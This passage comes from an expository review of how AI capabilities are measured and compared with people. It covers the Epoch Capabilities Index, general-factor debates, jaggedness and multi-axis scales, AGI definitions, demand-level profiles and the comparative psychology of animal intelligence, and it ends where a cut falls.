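C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 should then score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. With a slope of 0.2, they should score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The steeper benchmark separates models near its own difficulty better, but it is nearly useless for telling a model at 160 from one at 170. A computer searches for the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) that best match all the known scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results link their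 tests.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore chose two fixed points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which holds only if the S-shaped curve is correct.

Each model gets only one C, so the formula can't represent a model that is much better at mathematics than at anything else. Epoch AI gives the example of a model whose mathematics results would fit a general score of 160, but whose weaker results in other subjects bring it down to 155. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for particular subjects.

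The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival evaluation method, object that the scale also shifts whenever new models and benchmarks are added to the data. Epoch AI accepts that this moves values slightly. More fundamentally, the team argues that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also call them jagged.

The two claims are compatible, because a general factor describes differences among models, and jaggedness is a comparison with people. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on algebra and 5%, 10% and 15% on reading clocks. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one component accounts for all the variance. If people score 50% on algebra and 90% on clocks, all three models are still very uneven relative to people. The ADeLe Team also notes that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has or every model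 lacks, because it produces no differences between them. A strong general factor makes it easier to rank AI models against one another, but it helps place them above or below people only if people's scores follow the same pattern.

### One shared ability, or many bought together

Burnham's essay describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but developers with enough money pay for all the improvements at once because customers want models that can do many things.

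Two skills that share no underlying ability can still correlate strongly across models if both depend on the developer's budget. Suppose that improving one skill does nothing for the other, and that a model's score for each is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the developer's budget and is the same for both skills. The other depends on how well the developer's work on that one skill happened to go. If the budget part has a variance of 3 across models and each separate part has a variance of 1, each skill's total variance is 4. The two skills have 3 of that in common, so they correlate at 3/4, or 0.75, which is slightly above the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found.

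The same sum would describe the deep world if "budget" were replaced by "general ability". The correlation is 0.75 either way.

Psychologists have had a version of this dispute since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson argued that g could arise from overlap in the abilities that tests draw on. If there are 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 75 of them, two tests will share about 56, and their scores will correlate at roughly 56/75, or 0.75 again. Here, too, no single ability is responsible for the correlation. For language models, the overlap might come from training data, since most developers start from similar collections of internet text. Work on one skill would then partly improve another, so Thomson's explanation falls between the deep and contingent worlds.

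Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. One reason is that Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that take many steps, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers this weak evidence because the second component is faint. He gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if a single ability determined performance on every task. But he allows that training on such material might improve other skills too.

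AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of ordinary text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

### What a weaker general factor shows

The budget example also helps to test Krakauer's rise and fall. Suppose we look only at models with similar budgets, so that the variance of the budget part is 0.5 instead of 3, and everything else stays the same. The correlation drops to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and the first component's share of the two tests falls from 87.5% to 67%. Both fall only because the models are closer together in budget. The skills are as unrelated as before, and no developer has started to specialise.

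The drop to 64% in Krakauer's last period is too uncertain to need even this explanation, because it comes from four models. If four models had random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would still have a share of about 60% on average. In Krakauer's own check with shuffled scores, 5% of the shuffles for seven models gave a share of 64% or more, and such results would be much more common with four models. He acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor in this period, and no second factor passed the test in any other period.

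Krakauer's better evidence comes from five tests, the original four plus a set of difficult science questions. The share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He argues that the general factor can't be a side effect of general progress, because models released within a few months of one another had little time to be affected by it. When he removed the trend over time from the scores of all 19 models with complete results, the share fell from 90% to 77%, but a clear general factor remained.

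However, models released in the same month can have very different budgets, and removing the trend over time doesn't remove that difference. In the budget example, a share of 92% on five tests requires a budget variance of 9, and a share of 77% requires about 2.5. The standard deviation would therefore have to fall from 3 to about 1.6, which is quite plausible between two groups of seven models. Models in the second period ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19, to much stronger ones such as GPT-4. By the third period, the average score had risen from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ.

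Real specialisation could produce the same result. If the budget variance stays at 3 and each separate variance rises from 1 to 6, the correlation is 3/9, or 0.33 again. The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two variances. To find out which variance changed, an analyst would have to compare the spread of the original scores in each period, but Krakauer's method first rescales every test to a variance of 1.

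After Krakauer subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative. He concludes that models trade off some abilities against others, such as knowledge against coding. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. When the component weights the tests nearly equally, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so a model with above-average remainders on some tests must have below-average ones on others. Five such remainders with equal variances have an average correlation of −1/4 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

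Among these leftovers, competition mathematics still correlated with the science questions at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This suggests two groups of related skills beneath the general factor. However, the first correlation fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, and each period included only seven models.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

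If budgets explain why test scores rise together, the correlations between scores should be weaker among models that cost about the same to build. Developers often keep budgets secret, but the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is a rough substitute. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. He predicted each model's scores from its size, using an S-shaped curve like Epoch AI's with an added minimum for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 before he removed the influence of size and 0.48 afterwards, so size accounts for some of the pattern but not most of it. However, size is only part of a training budget, and two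 models with the same number of parameters can differ widely in the quantity and quality of their training data.

Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. A standard analysis of his data gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. His own model, which includes size and converts the scores to a scale based on odds, gave three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. When he converted the scores without including size, the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change came from the conversion, and adding size made almost no difference. The number of abilities an analysis finds can depend on the scale of the scores, just as which of two systems ranks higher can depend on whether an evaluator averages percentages or odds.

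*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a word such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of stated relations with other abilities, which results can then support or contradict. For example, a researcher would have to say, before analyzing the results, which tests should rise with reasoning and which should not. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets up a simple test of this kind by comparing statistical models. In one model, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and these abilities are uncorrelated. In another, a single ability explains all the correlations between benchmarks. If there is a positive manifold, the first model is wrong, but that doesn't establish the second, since budgets and overlapping skills would also produce correlations.

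The ADeLe team defines abilities before looking at any scores. It rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities, such as attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and then estimates each model's level on each one. These profiles predicted fairly well which tasks 15 models would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks, scoring between 0.73 and 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If 18 numbers consistently predicted new results much better than one number, that would be evidence that the results don't depend on a single shared ability alone, though a shared ability could still have a large influence on all 18.

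Burnham suggests finding a test of something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether models' scores on it still follow the general factor. They should if scores rise together because of a deep, general ability. He sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training, and tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention than tests on which they do well.

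Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models picture puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. Scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The upper end of that range is close to Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories. Scores on the study's full set of tests, which also covers keeping track of hidden objects and adapting to changed rules, had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

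An experiment could get closer to the cause than any of these comparisons. Researchers could take two copies of one model, give one of them extra training on programming alone, and then test both on skills that have little to do with code, such as reading clocks or understanding stories. If scores rise together only because developers work on many skills at once (the "contingent" world), the extra training should not improve those other skills. If getting better at one skill also improves others (the "deep" world), they should improve along with programming. The result would probably fall somewhere in between, so it would be useful to measure how many points the other skills gain for every 10 points gained in programming.

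That figure matters for forecasts. Burnham sees no reason in principle why developers couldn't train models on everything, but in a contingent world they would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Progress would look general as long as investment kept growing, but a skill that nobody paid to improve would not improve.

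## Placing humans and AI systems on the same scale

Scores on different tests are less closely correlated when the results include people as well as AI models. Most people solve nearly every question in some tests of abstract reasoning but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Researchers have tried several ways of putting people and models on a common scale. Each method requires choosing which people to use for comparison and which abilities to count, and these choices can determine whether a model ranks above or below the human level.

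### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, start from a model's z-scores, its distances from the human average in human standard deviations. A single extreme z-score could swamp all the others, so they clip it at a limit, such as 3 or −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[Σ(z − z̄)² ÷ N]

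The worked example has two tasks. On the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.96 points above the human average. The human standard deviation was 3.5, so the model's z-score is 6.96 ÷ 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, the model scored 41%. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives the model a z-score of −1.02. The average of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each lies 1.50 from it, so J is 1.50.

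| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, but it improved much more on the puzzles, so its profile is smoother. A J of 0 means that a model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model that is bad at everything can still have a perfectly smooth profile.

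The index depends on the list of tasks. Suppose an evaluator counts the mathematics task twice, so that Gemini 2.5 Pro has z-scores of 1.99, 1.99 and −1.02. J falls from 1.50 to 1.42, and the average doubles from 0.49 to 0.99. If the evaluator counts the visual task twice instead, J is again 1.42, but the average drops to −0.02. The same model is therefore about one standard deviation above the human average or close to it, depending on which task is counted twice. A list with separate tests of algebra, geometry and calculus but only one test of vision would unintentionally have much the same effect as counting mathematics twice.

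The choice of reference group matters as much. In the example, the mathematics score is relative to experts and the visual score to a general group. Most adults would get close to zero on the AIME, so if ordinary adults were the reference group for both tasks, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, making both look considerably more uneven than they do in the table.

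Clipping also hides unevenness among abilities far above the human level. A system that was 3 standard deviations ahead of people on half of its tasks and 30 ahead on the rest would have a J of 0. As models pass the limit on more tasks, J will tend to fall even if their abilities are becoming more uneven.

Morris and colleagues use the two-task calculation to illustrate their method, not to judge the Gemini models. They also suggest tracking a model's floor, the general level it reaches across all tasks. If the floor is the lowest z-score, it rose from −1.02 to 0.47 between the two models. Counting a task twice can't change this figure, but adding one task that the model does badly can lower it a lot.

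### Four axes and nine groups of people

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each test-taker a single number, so a test-taker with a higher number should do better on every benchmark than one with a lower number. The index therefore can't represent a person who beats a model at puzzles but loses to it at chemistry. One extended version could place people on a single axis only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

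In September 2026, they replaced the single axis with four. Each test-taker has a level on each of four skills (θ₁ to θ₄). Each benchmark has a positive weight for each skill (a₁ to a₄), a difficulty d, and a score g that a test-taker could get by guessing. In outline, the expected score is:

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index. An invented example with two skills shows how this allows a person and an AI model to each score higher on a different test. Suppose the person has a level of 2 in puzzles and −1 in science, while the model has 0 in puzzles and 2 in science. On a puzzle test with a weight of 2 on puzzles, no weight on science, a difficulty of 1 and no chance of guessing correctly, the person should score 95% and the model 27%. On a science test with four options per question, a weight of 2 on science, no weight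 on puzzles and the same difficulty, the person should score 29% and the model 96%.

The formula adds the skills together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. A version halfway between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

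The model groups human scores into nine "tiers" and treats each tier as a test-taker alongside the AI models. The tiers include the Average Human, the Skilled Generalist, the Domain Expert, the Top Performer, committees of experts and two groups of high-school students. Together they have only 52 scores, and two tiers have one score each. The AI results are also sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six.

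With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore added two assumptions. The first is a strict order among some of the human tiers. For example, a Domain Expert must be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist at every skill, and a committee must be at least as good as one of its members. They left the order open where it wasn't obvious, as between a Top Performer and a committee of experts. The second assumption is that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last, especially after a long interval, though strong enough data can overrule this. With both assumptions, every run produced the same four axes.

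| Axis | Tests that define it | The best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Probably above the Average Human, near the Skilled Generalist and below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Hard questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics | Above every tier, with a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with the Skilled Generalist |
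| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests | Below people, but the newest models never took the main tests |

The lead in science overstates how capable AI models are as scientists. Every model released since 2023 and placed on that axis is above the human tiers, including some that couldn't do a scientist's job. The developers take this to mean that the tests mostly measure recall across a whole field. Even people with a doctorate in the subject scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests.

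The human lead on the oldest tests is even weaker. Nobody has run the eight benchmarks that best define the Legacy QA axis on a model released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them already scored around 90%.

Four axes predict scores much better than one. The developers estimated how well each version would predict scores it hadn't seen, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities. The one-axis version trailed the full four-axis version by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, so the gap is far too large to be luck. A three-axis version trailed by 191, and a four-axis version without the two added assumptions trailed by 107.

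This comparison supports using several axes, but not the assumed order of the human tiers. Adding that order alone did not improve the predictions, which were 109 points behind the final version with it and 107 without it. They improved only with the assumption about families of AI models. Most of the test-takers are AI models, so the comparison also provides little evidence about how accurately the final version places people.

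The developers ran the final version ten times. Six runs gave the positions in the table. In the other four, the human tiers were on average 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities, 1.58 higher on Legacy QA and 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence. These shifts put the best AI models below the Average Human on Fluid Intelligence and close to overtaking every tier on Agentic Capabilities. Both groups of runs fit the known scores equally well. The formula adds skills together, so a person's score can often be explained by more of one skill or more of another, and there are too few human scores to choose between the explanations.

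The science axis was the only one that hardly moved, shifting by an average of 0.04, and it is also based on the most human scores. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the best models outscore people on tests of scientific knowledge, but whether they outscore the average person on abstract puzzles depends on which runs one trusts.

The position of experts on Fluid Intelligence is less well supported than either. The Domain Expert tier has 13 scores, and none comes from the three tests that define that axis. Its position there is based largely on the assumption that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. This is plausible for groups, although a chemist's training doesn't obviously improve performance on coloured grids. The developers' forecast that AI models will reach the Domain Expert tier on this axis by spring 2027 depends on the same assumption.

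Even the average person's score is uncertain. On ARC-AGI-1, it is 77% in the four-axis model, while Morris and colleagues use 64.2%. The two samples may have worked on different sets of puzzles. If the jaggedness index used 77% as the average with the same standard deviation, Gemini 3 Pro's visual z-score would fall from 0.47 to −0.09, and its J would rise from 0.91 to 1.19.

### A fixed list of human abilities

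The four axes were derived from test results, so a different set of benchmarks could produce different axes. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid this by choosing the abilities in advance. They define artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis. The list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and evaluators test them with tasks adapted from human psychological tests.

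| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

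Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning that neither could stably learn and keep new information from recent experience. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed the total scores as 27% and 57%. These totals are for two older models, so they can't show how much the newest models have improved.

A fixed list of abilities makes it harder to declare too early that a system has reached AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, says this one prevents a system from passing on a favourable subset of abilities. It also notes that the definition measures breadth by coverage of the ten abilities and doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. A system could in principle reach 100% and still learn slowly outside the list, which is the weakness that Chollet's definition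 of intelligence was meant to expose.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the ten scores lets a high score in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. The cap of 10% per ability limits this, since a model gets no extra credit for mathematics beyond the adult standard. But a system could still score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and a person without it would need constant care.

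Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them would give too much weight to the lowest ones. GPT-5's geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be 0% because it scores zero in memory storage. If it reached a tenth of the adult standard there, its geometric mean would rise to 49%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 58%.

Equal weights also make the score depend on how the list divides the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes an influential version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities and treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and given nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. They also leave out six physical and sensory abilities on the theory's list, including smell, touch and movement. They say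 that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. A chatbot would presumably score zero on all six, and if these were added to the original ten with equal weight, GPT-5's score would drop to 36%.

This method's human standard is a fixed threshold for each of ten abilities, and not every well-educated adult would reach all ten. A deaf professor, for example, would lose most of the points for auditory processing. This doesn't matter much if the score is only a target for machines, but it means that a score below 100% isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence.

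A more serious difficulty is that the list is derived from differences between people. The ADeLe Team objects that factor analysis misses any ability on which AI models don't differ, and the same applies to people. The list may therefore omit the abilities that people take for granted, and an AI system could lack one of those without losing a point. Evaluators can add such abilities themselves, and the list of Hendrycks and colleagues does include everyday common sense, but the theory doesn't guarantee that evaluators will think of them all.

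### Scales based on what tasks demand

Demand-level scales rate the difficulty of each question separately for each ability it requires. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains them by comparison with the high jump. An athlete who has cleared 85% of their jumps may be excellent or may have kept the bar low. Knowing that they can clear two metres is more useful, because it predicts how they will do at any height.

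In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (the ADeLe Team) introduced scales of this kind for 18 abilities. For each ability, experts describe what a question at each level requires, from 0 (none of the ability) to 5 or more. A language model then uses these descriptions to rate thousands of benchmark questions, without seeing how any AI system answered them. A question might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 1 for knowledge of history. Once a system has answered enough of the questions, researchers can plot its success rate against the level required for each ability and see where it starts to fail.

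Unlike the Epoch index, the ratings don't shift when new AI models appear. The ADeLe Team also argues that they can settle some disputes about whether AI can reason, because the scales show up to what level each system can do so. The team contrasts its scales with a set from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for which experts judge AI systems' levels directly instead of calculating them from test results.

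As a rule of thumb, each level on these scales should be about ten times rarer among people than the one below. Between 10% and 100% of the world's population should succeed at the lowest level, 1% to 10% at the next, and so on. If the rule held for every ability, level 3 in attention would be as rare among people as level 3 in knowledge, and a profile of levels could be compared directly with the human population.

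Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, found that it doesn't hold. They define a question's level by the share of the world's people who could answer it, p, as:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a question that 1 person in 100 could answer has a level of 2. To find the base that best fitted each ability, the researchers compared the experts' levels for questions from school examinations and reasoning tests with estimates of the proportion of people who could answer each question.

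The base was about 32 for volume (the amount of work a question involves), 17 for attention, 6.7 for thinking about one's own thinking, and 5.1 for knowledge. Moving from level 1 to level 3 makes success about 290 times rarer in attention (17²) but only 26 times rarer in knowledge (5.1²). The base was about 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning, so people would do roughly as well on questions rated hard as on those rated easy. For understanding other people's minds, higher-rated questions appeared slightly easier, probably because there were too few of them. A system with the same level in all 18 abilities would look smooth on the original scales but very uneven compared with people.

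The estimates of p are the weak point. Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p. In a typical request, they described a mathematics question that 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international survey had answered correctly, and asked what share of the world's population would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting.

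In a check of the method, language models were given the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On a set of short reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for assuming that the subgroup was typical. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates on that test was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own rates, so the unadjusted rates were a better guide to which questions were harder. Extending a result from a sample of pupils to the whole world is a much bigger step than either check tested.

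A scale based on the world's whole population would also set a low standard for "human-level". As Romero and colleagues point out, that population includes babies and people with dementia, so AI systems may meet its average more easily than that of educated, healthy adults. They answer that the choice of population only fixes the units, much as the freezing point of water fixes the zero of the Celsius scale, and that any group of people can have its own profile on the same scale.

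A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that, according to Morris and colleagues, distinguishes breadth of competence from ability in narrow tasks. Suppose two systems each solve 50 of 100 tasks, one the 50 easiest and the other a mix of easy and hard ones. The first is easier to describe with a single level. But if the tasks are ranked by how hard they are for people, the second may seem less general only because different tasks are hard for it.

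### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues used demand levels to assess whether an AI system suits a particular job. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 benchmark questions. They started with 18 abilities, dropped two because the AI raters couldn't agree on the demands, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions tended to require several abilities at once.

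All six models had profiles of a similar shape. On the study's scale, their average level was 5.59 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) and 0.29 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). The models differed much less from one another, with averages across all eight groups ranging from about 2.6 to 3.7.

The apparent jaggedness could partly reflect how strictly the experts wrote each scale. A level 4 in one ability isn't meant to equal a level 4 in another, and Prunty and colleagues don't claim that any level corresponds to a fixed share of people. If the level descriptions were stricter for object permanence, all six models would have the same dip. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same questions, and no human workers have profiles yet. Comparisons between models are safer because all the models were scored on the same scale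 for each ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro's biggest lead, for example, was in planning actions and imagining their results.

In Prunty and colleagues' study, a question's most difficult demand counts most, so an AI model's weakest relevant ability tends to limit its performance. The four-axis model instead assumes that strengths make up for weaknesses. Neither group of researchers had direct evidence about how abilities combine in real work. The four-axis developers kept the version that their data could support, and Prunty and colleagues chose their rule because it best recovered the abilities of simulated test-takers.

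The simulations also revealed a problem with adding people to the scale. The method recovered each simulated test-taker's relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between the true and estimated patterns. But the correlation for overall level was only 0.12 when the researchers allowed each test-taker a separate baseline, compared with 0.98 when all test-takers shared one. The researchers had generated the simulated answers with a shared baseline, so this result shows that the method works if that assumption is true, but not whether people and language models share a baseline.

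People took part in the study only as judges of their own work. The researchers surveyed employees in six areas, including warehouses, offices and customer service, and kept the answers of 410. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job, then chose the five most important abilities for each activity and divided 100 points among those abilities. The researchers used the points as weights to calculate how well each AI model suited each activity.

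The employees gave much of the weight to planning, memory and language for almost every activity. Partly as a result, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. When the researchers varied how far strengths could make up for weaknesses, it lost the lead only in administration at the most extreme setting. The choice of weights therefore made little difference to which of these models ranked first, but it could matter much more when comparing a model with a person, because their strengths differ.

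The survey may also have missed abilities that people use without noticing. Employees seldom chose object permanence or spatial reasoning, and Prunty and colleagues suspect this is because such abilities are hard to introspect on, not because work rarely needs them. A warehouse worker who turns away from a pallet remembers without effort that it is still there. Employers can usually ignore abilities like this because every applicant has them, but they can't assume that an AI system does.

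As a next step, the researchers propose giving human workers a selection of the same questions. Each person could answer only a small fraction of the 19,535, so the study would need many people and a careful choice of questions. The current set is also mostly text, and would need more tests of perception and physical surroundings to measure much of what the warehouse worker does.

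## Whether animal intelligence forms a ladder

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, argued about common scales of intelligence long before anyone tested AI models. Many people picture animal intelligence as a ladder, with fish near the bottom, then reptiles, rats, monkeys and apes, and humans at the top. Laland and Seed (2021) observe in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that people have considered themselves intellectually superior for millennia, although what makes human thinking unique remains poorly understood.

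### The ladder and the tree

Aristotle ranked living things from plants through animals to humans, and medieval scholars extended the ranking upwards to the angels and God. It became known as the ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*. In the twentieth century, many psychologists still compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if each showed an earlier stage of the human mind.

In a 1969 article subtitled "Why there is no theory in comparative psychology", William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the habit of ranking animals on a ladder. They argued that living species are the tips of branches, not stages on the way to something else. Humans did not descend from goldfish, and the two lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they separated. The series rat, cat, monkey doesn't follow the order of relatedness either, because rats are more closely related to monkeys than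 cats are. Brodbeck and Brodbeck (2015) note in *It's just evolution* that Sara Shettleworth and others later made similar complaints about researchers who compared species merely for the sake of comparing them.

This criticism rules out the ladder as a history of evolution, but species might still form a ladder of ability. Giraffes and mice are both at the tips of branches on the tree of life, and we can still rank them by height. Ranking species by intelligence would make sense if those that did better at one kind of problem also tended to do better at the others.

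### Macphail's hypothesis and the food-storing birds

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail concluded that there were "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence, with humans as the one exception. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarises his view as being that animals behave intelligently mainly by learning associations, and that humans differ because only they have a specialised capacity for language. On this view, vertebrates would share a common scale with only two levels, one for humans and one for all other species.

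Macphail attributed apparent differences between species to what he called contextual variables. A fish may fail a test because it can't see the signal, can't easily make the required movement or isn't hungry enough to try. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before attributing the failure to low intelligence. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, considers Macphail's hypothesis less implausible than it first appears, but says it may be impossible to disprove because researchers can never be sure that the conditions suit every species. Any difference they find could still be attributed to a contextual variable that nobody has identified.

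Birds that store food are hard to reconcile with Macphail's view. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and digs many of them up months later. According to *Crossing the Rubicon*, birds that store a lot of food seem to learn about places better than other birds, and they have a larger hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* contrasts his view with the ecological view, which holds that species evolve mental adaptations to their surroundings just as they evolve physical ones. Macphail and Johan Bolhuis examined such cases and replied that none convincingly showed a difference in the processes of learning and memory themselves.

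A 1995 experiment by Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and colleagues makes that reply harder to accept. They tested four seed-storing species of the crow family on similar memory tasks. The nutcrackers did best when the birds had to remember a place, but not when they had to remember a colour. Weak motivation or clumsy pecking should have affected both tasks. The nutcrackers may have paid more attention to places rather than having a special memory for them, so Macphail could still have been right about the underlying process. Either way, the nutcrackers would be better at finding seeds, and how the four species rank on memory depends on what they have to remember.

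### General factors within a species

Some researchers give many animals of one species the same set of tests to look for a general factor, a single dimension that would explain why animals that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence from rodents and primates was consistent with general intelligence, although researchers still needed to validate that interpretation. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in primates, mice, dogs and some birds, and says that it typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in test scores. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports evidence of a general factor in pigeons.

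The correlations behind these factors are usually weak. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between cognitive tests and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), well below the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.185, the first principal component accounts for 39% of the variance, compared with 25% if the tests are unrelated. A factor that accounts for 40% of the variance can therefore come from tests that are only weakly correlated.

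Small samples add to the doubt. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, describes three earlier studies in which 6, 8 and 12 of 15 correlations were below 0.25. Such studies typically tested fewer than 20 animals. With 20 animals, two unrelated tests would by chance show a correlation stronger than 0.25, positive or negative, about 29% of the time.

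But weak correlations don't rule out a strong general factor, because the tests may be unreliable. Cauchoix and colleagues (2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species to see how consistently individuals performed. Average repeatability, the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was only 0.15 to 0.28. If two tests measured the same ability and each had a repeatability of 0.25, their scores would correlate at 0.25. An observed correlation of 0.185 would then correspond to an underlying one of 0.74. That figure is only illustrative, because the calculation mixes results from different sets of studies. To estimate the true correlation, researchers would need to test each animal several times on every task.

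A real general factor might also reflect something other than intelligence. A dog that loves food, for example, will probably try harder on every test with a food reward. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor in dogs as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it. The researchers therefore checked how this factor related to the dogs' tendency to explore and interest in new things.

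### Why a factor within a species doesn't rank species

Even if someone proved that every species has a strong general factor, that wouldn't rank the species, as these invented scores show.

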